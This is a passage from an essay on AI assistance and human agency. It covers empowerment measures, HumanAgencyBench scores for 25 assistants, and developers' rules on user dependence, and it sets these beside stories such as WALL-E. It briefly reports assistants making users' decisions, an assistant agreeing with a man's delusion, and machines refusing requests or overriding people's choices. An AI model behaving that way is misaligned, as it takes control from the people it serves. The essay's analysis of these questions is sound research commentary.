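A second approach avoids asking what the person wants. The machine tries to preserve or increase her empowerment, which measures how much her actions can influence what happens next. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the standard definition, the maximum mutual information between a sequence of actions and what the agent senses afterwards. Written out for actions *A* and later states *S*, it is

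empowerment = max [H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)].

H(*S*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about where she will end up. H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did. The difference is how much we learn about the outcome from knowing her action, and "max" means we use the way of choosing actions that makes this difference largest.

Suppose a woman in a building with eight rooms can reliably go to any of them and chooses each equally often. An observer starts with log₂(8) = 3 bits of uncertainty about which room she will be in. Knowing her choice removes all of it, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If a machine decides where she goes, knowing her choice removes none of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 0, even if the machine moves her to a different room every hour.

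| What the machine does | Her empowerment |
|---|---|
| Lets her go to any of the eight rooms | 3 bits |
| Locks four of them | 2 bits |
| Obeys her half the time and otherwise picks one of the eight at random | about 0.8 bits |
| Decides where she goes | 0 bits |

In the third row, she gets her way more than half the time, counting the occasions when the machine happens to pick the room she wanted, but she has lost nearly three-quarters of her empowerment.

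*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) shows that an assistant can estimate and increase a person's empowerment without working out their goals. Underhill's pretence wouldn't mislead such a machine, since it doesn't rely on what he says or shows he likes. Locking the kitchen would also lower his empowerment, which the machine is meant to increase. *AvE* (2020) tested an approximate version of the idea on real people remotely controlling a machine in a simulation.

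However, the measure has serious limits as a guide to a good life. One is that it counts options people may never use. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats empowerment as potential influence and notes that the calculation doesn't predict what the person will do. The Axiom's passengers can use the pool, so it raises their measured empowerment even though hardly anyone swims.

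The measure also counts all rooms equally. A machine could raise the woman's empowerment from 3 bits to 4 by locking the room where her family lives and opening nine broom cupboards, because she could then reach sixteen rooms instead of eight. Engineers could give some rooms more weight than others, but the machine would again need information about what she cares about.

Another limit is that increasing one person's influence can reduce someone else's. Suppose a couple share a thermostat with eight settings, and a machine always obeys the wife. She has 3 bits of influence over the temperature and her husband has none. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures how much a bystander's influence falls when an assistant helps someone else. It notes that earlier work mostly considered one assistant and one user, or treated other people as opponents. In *With Folded Hands*, Underhill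 loses influence this way when his neighbours in Two Rivers accept the humanoids' help.

Neither approach gives anyone something useful to do, so the captain of the improved Axiom would probably be as restless as before.

### Do today's assistants support agency?

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) take their epigraph from Kuno's speech and try to measure whether AI assistants leave people in charge of their own lives. They chose six kinds of behaviour and had one AI model write 500 simulated user requests for each. They sent these to 25 assistants, and a second model scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for faults.

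| Behaviour | What the test presents | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A user with an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A long paragraph with one false statement in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A user who asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
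| Encourage learning | A student who wants guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A user who proposes a romantic or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The scores varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall, but they did worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1 per cent. On important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent and xAI's averaged 17.8 per cent. Most assistants expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

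Newer models weren't reliably better. They asked far more clarifying questions than older models, most of which scored below 10 per cent on that measure. But on social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 12.7 per cent.

Some of these scores depend on a disputable idea of agency. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she is exhausted by a decision and asks it to decide for her. The benchmark rewards the assistant for declining, but one could equally say it has overruled her choice to delegate. Russell's machines that refuse requests raise the same question. Sturgeon and colleagues admit that people disagree about what agency requires, and they don't want developers to treat the scores as a target.

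The researchers also compared the marking model with 468 people, who scored 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the model's agreement with the people's average was 0.58, while individuals' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So the marking is about as consistent as this subject allows. But every test is a single exchange in English with an imaginary user, whereas people become dependent over months. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

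### The developers' own rules

AI companies now publish rules for their assistants, and some of these rules deal with dependence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It allows some reliance on Claude if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Claude needn't teach someone who only wants working code, but it should help her learn if she has said she wants to improve. The constitution also treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone asks about a legal activity that is dangerous only to herself, Claude should generally favour her autonomy over her safety.

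The Prime Directive made the humanoids do the reverse, so Anthropic's approach avoids the mistake Williamson warned about, whether or not anyone there had his story in mind. The test of reflection is harder to apply, because people may sincerely endorse their adaptive preferences. It also doesn't detect Russell's tragedy of the commons, in which each person has good reason to endorse skipping the lesson and the harm comes from everyone doing so.

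The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls the assistant a tool for empowering users and aims to maximise their autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section added that month, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. Users can't override this section. This is mildly paternalistic, because a lonely man who asks for a companion he can depend on completely won't get quite what he wants.

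In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant should encourage teenagers in trouble to involve parents or other trusted adults. The latest update, from 18 August 2026, clarifies how the assistant should handle relationships with teenagers and adds a section on being clear about its capabilities and limits. OpenAI's summary of the update mentions no change to the rule about real-world ties.

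These documents describe how the models are meant to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, presents the rules as a target rather than a description of its models' current behavior. Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowering conversations with Claude shows why the difference matters, since some users let Claude make decisions that they later regretted. A company that earns more when people use its assistant more also has a reason to interpret "reliance" generously.

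### Whether the stories distract from likelier harms

In a *New York Times* article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted, Russell says he is worried about machines that pursue the objectives people give them and make better decisions than people do. He says the Hollywood robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate people isn't the problem.

The gentler stories could mislead people too. People may overestimate how likely a vivid scenario is because it comes to mind easily. *The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)* (2022) presents the passengers' condition as a case of over-reliance on robots and faults the ship's security robots for not recognising WALL-E as an intruder. This treats Stanton's inventions as facts about robots, the mistake Yudkowsky warned against.

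There are more ordinary harms to worry about, such as a doctor missing a growth when the AI is switched off, or an assistant agreeing with a frightened man's delusion. These harms can occur without anything like total care, and they are, or may be, happening now.

The researchers don't seem badly distracted. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention *WALL-E* in part of one sentence in a long paper that also covers automated warfare and industrial accidents. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of dangers described by other researchers, puts over-reliance under human–computer interaction, one of its seven domains. The public may be more easily influenced, since far more people have seen the film than have read either paper.

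A more specific worry is that the stories assume everyone will be provided for. The humanoids work for free, and nobody on the Axiom seems to pay for food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a path on which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford basic necessities. Someone who pictures the future as life on the Axiom may focus on whether people will get enough exercise and overlook how they will afford to live.
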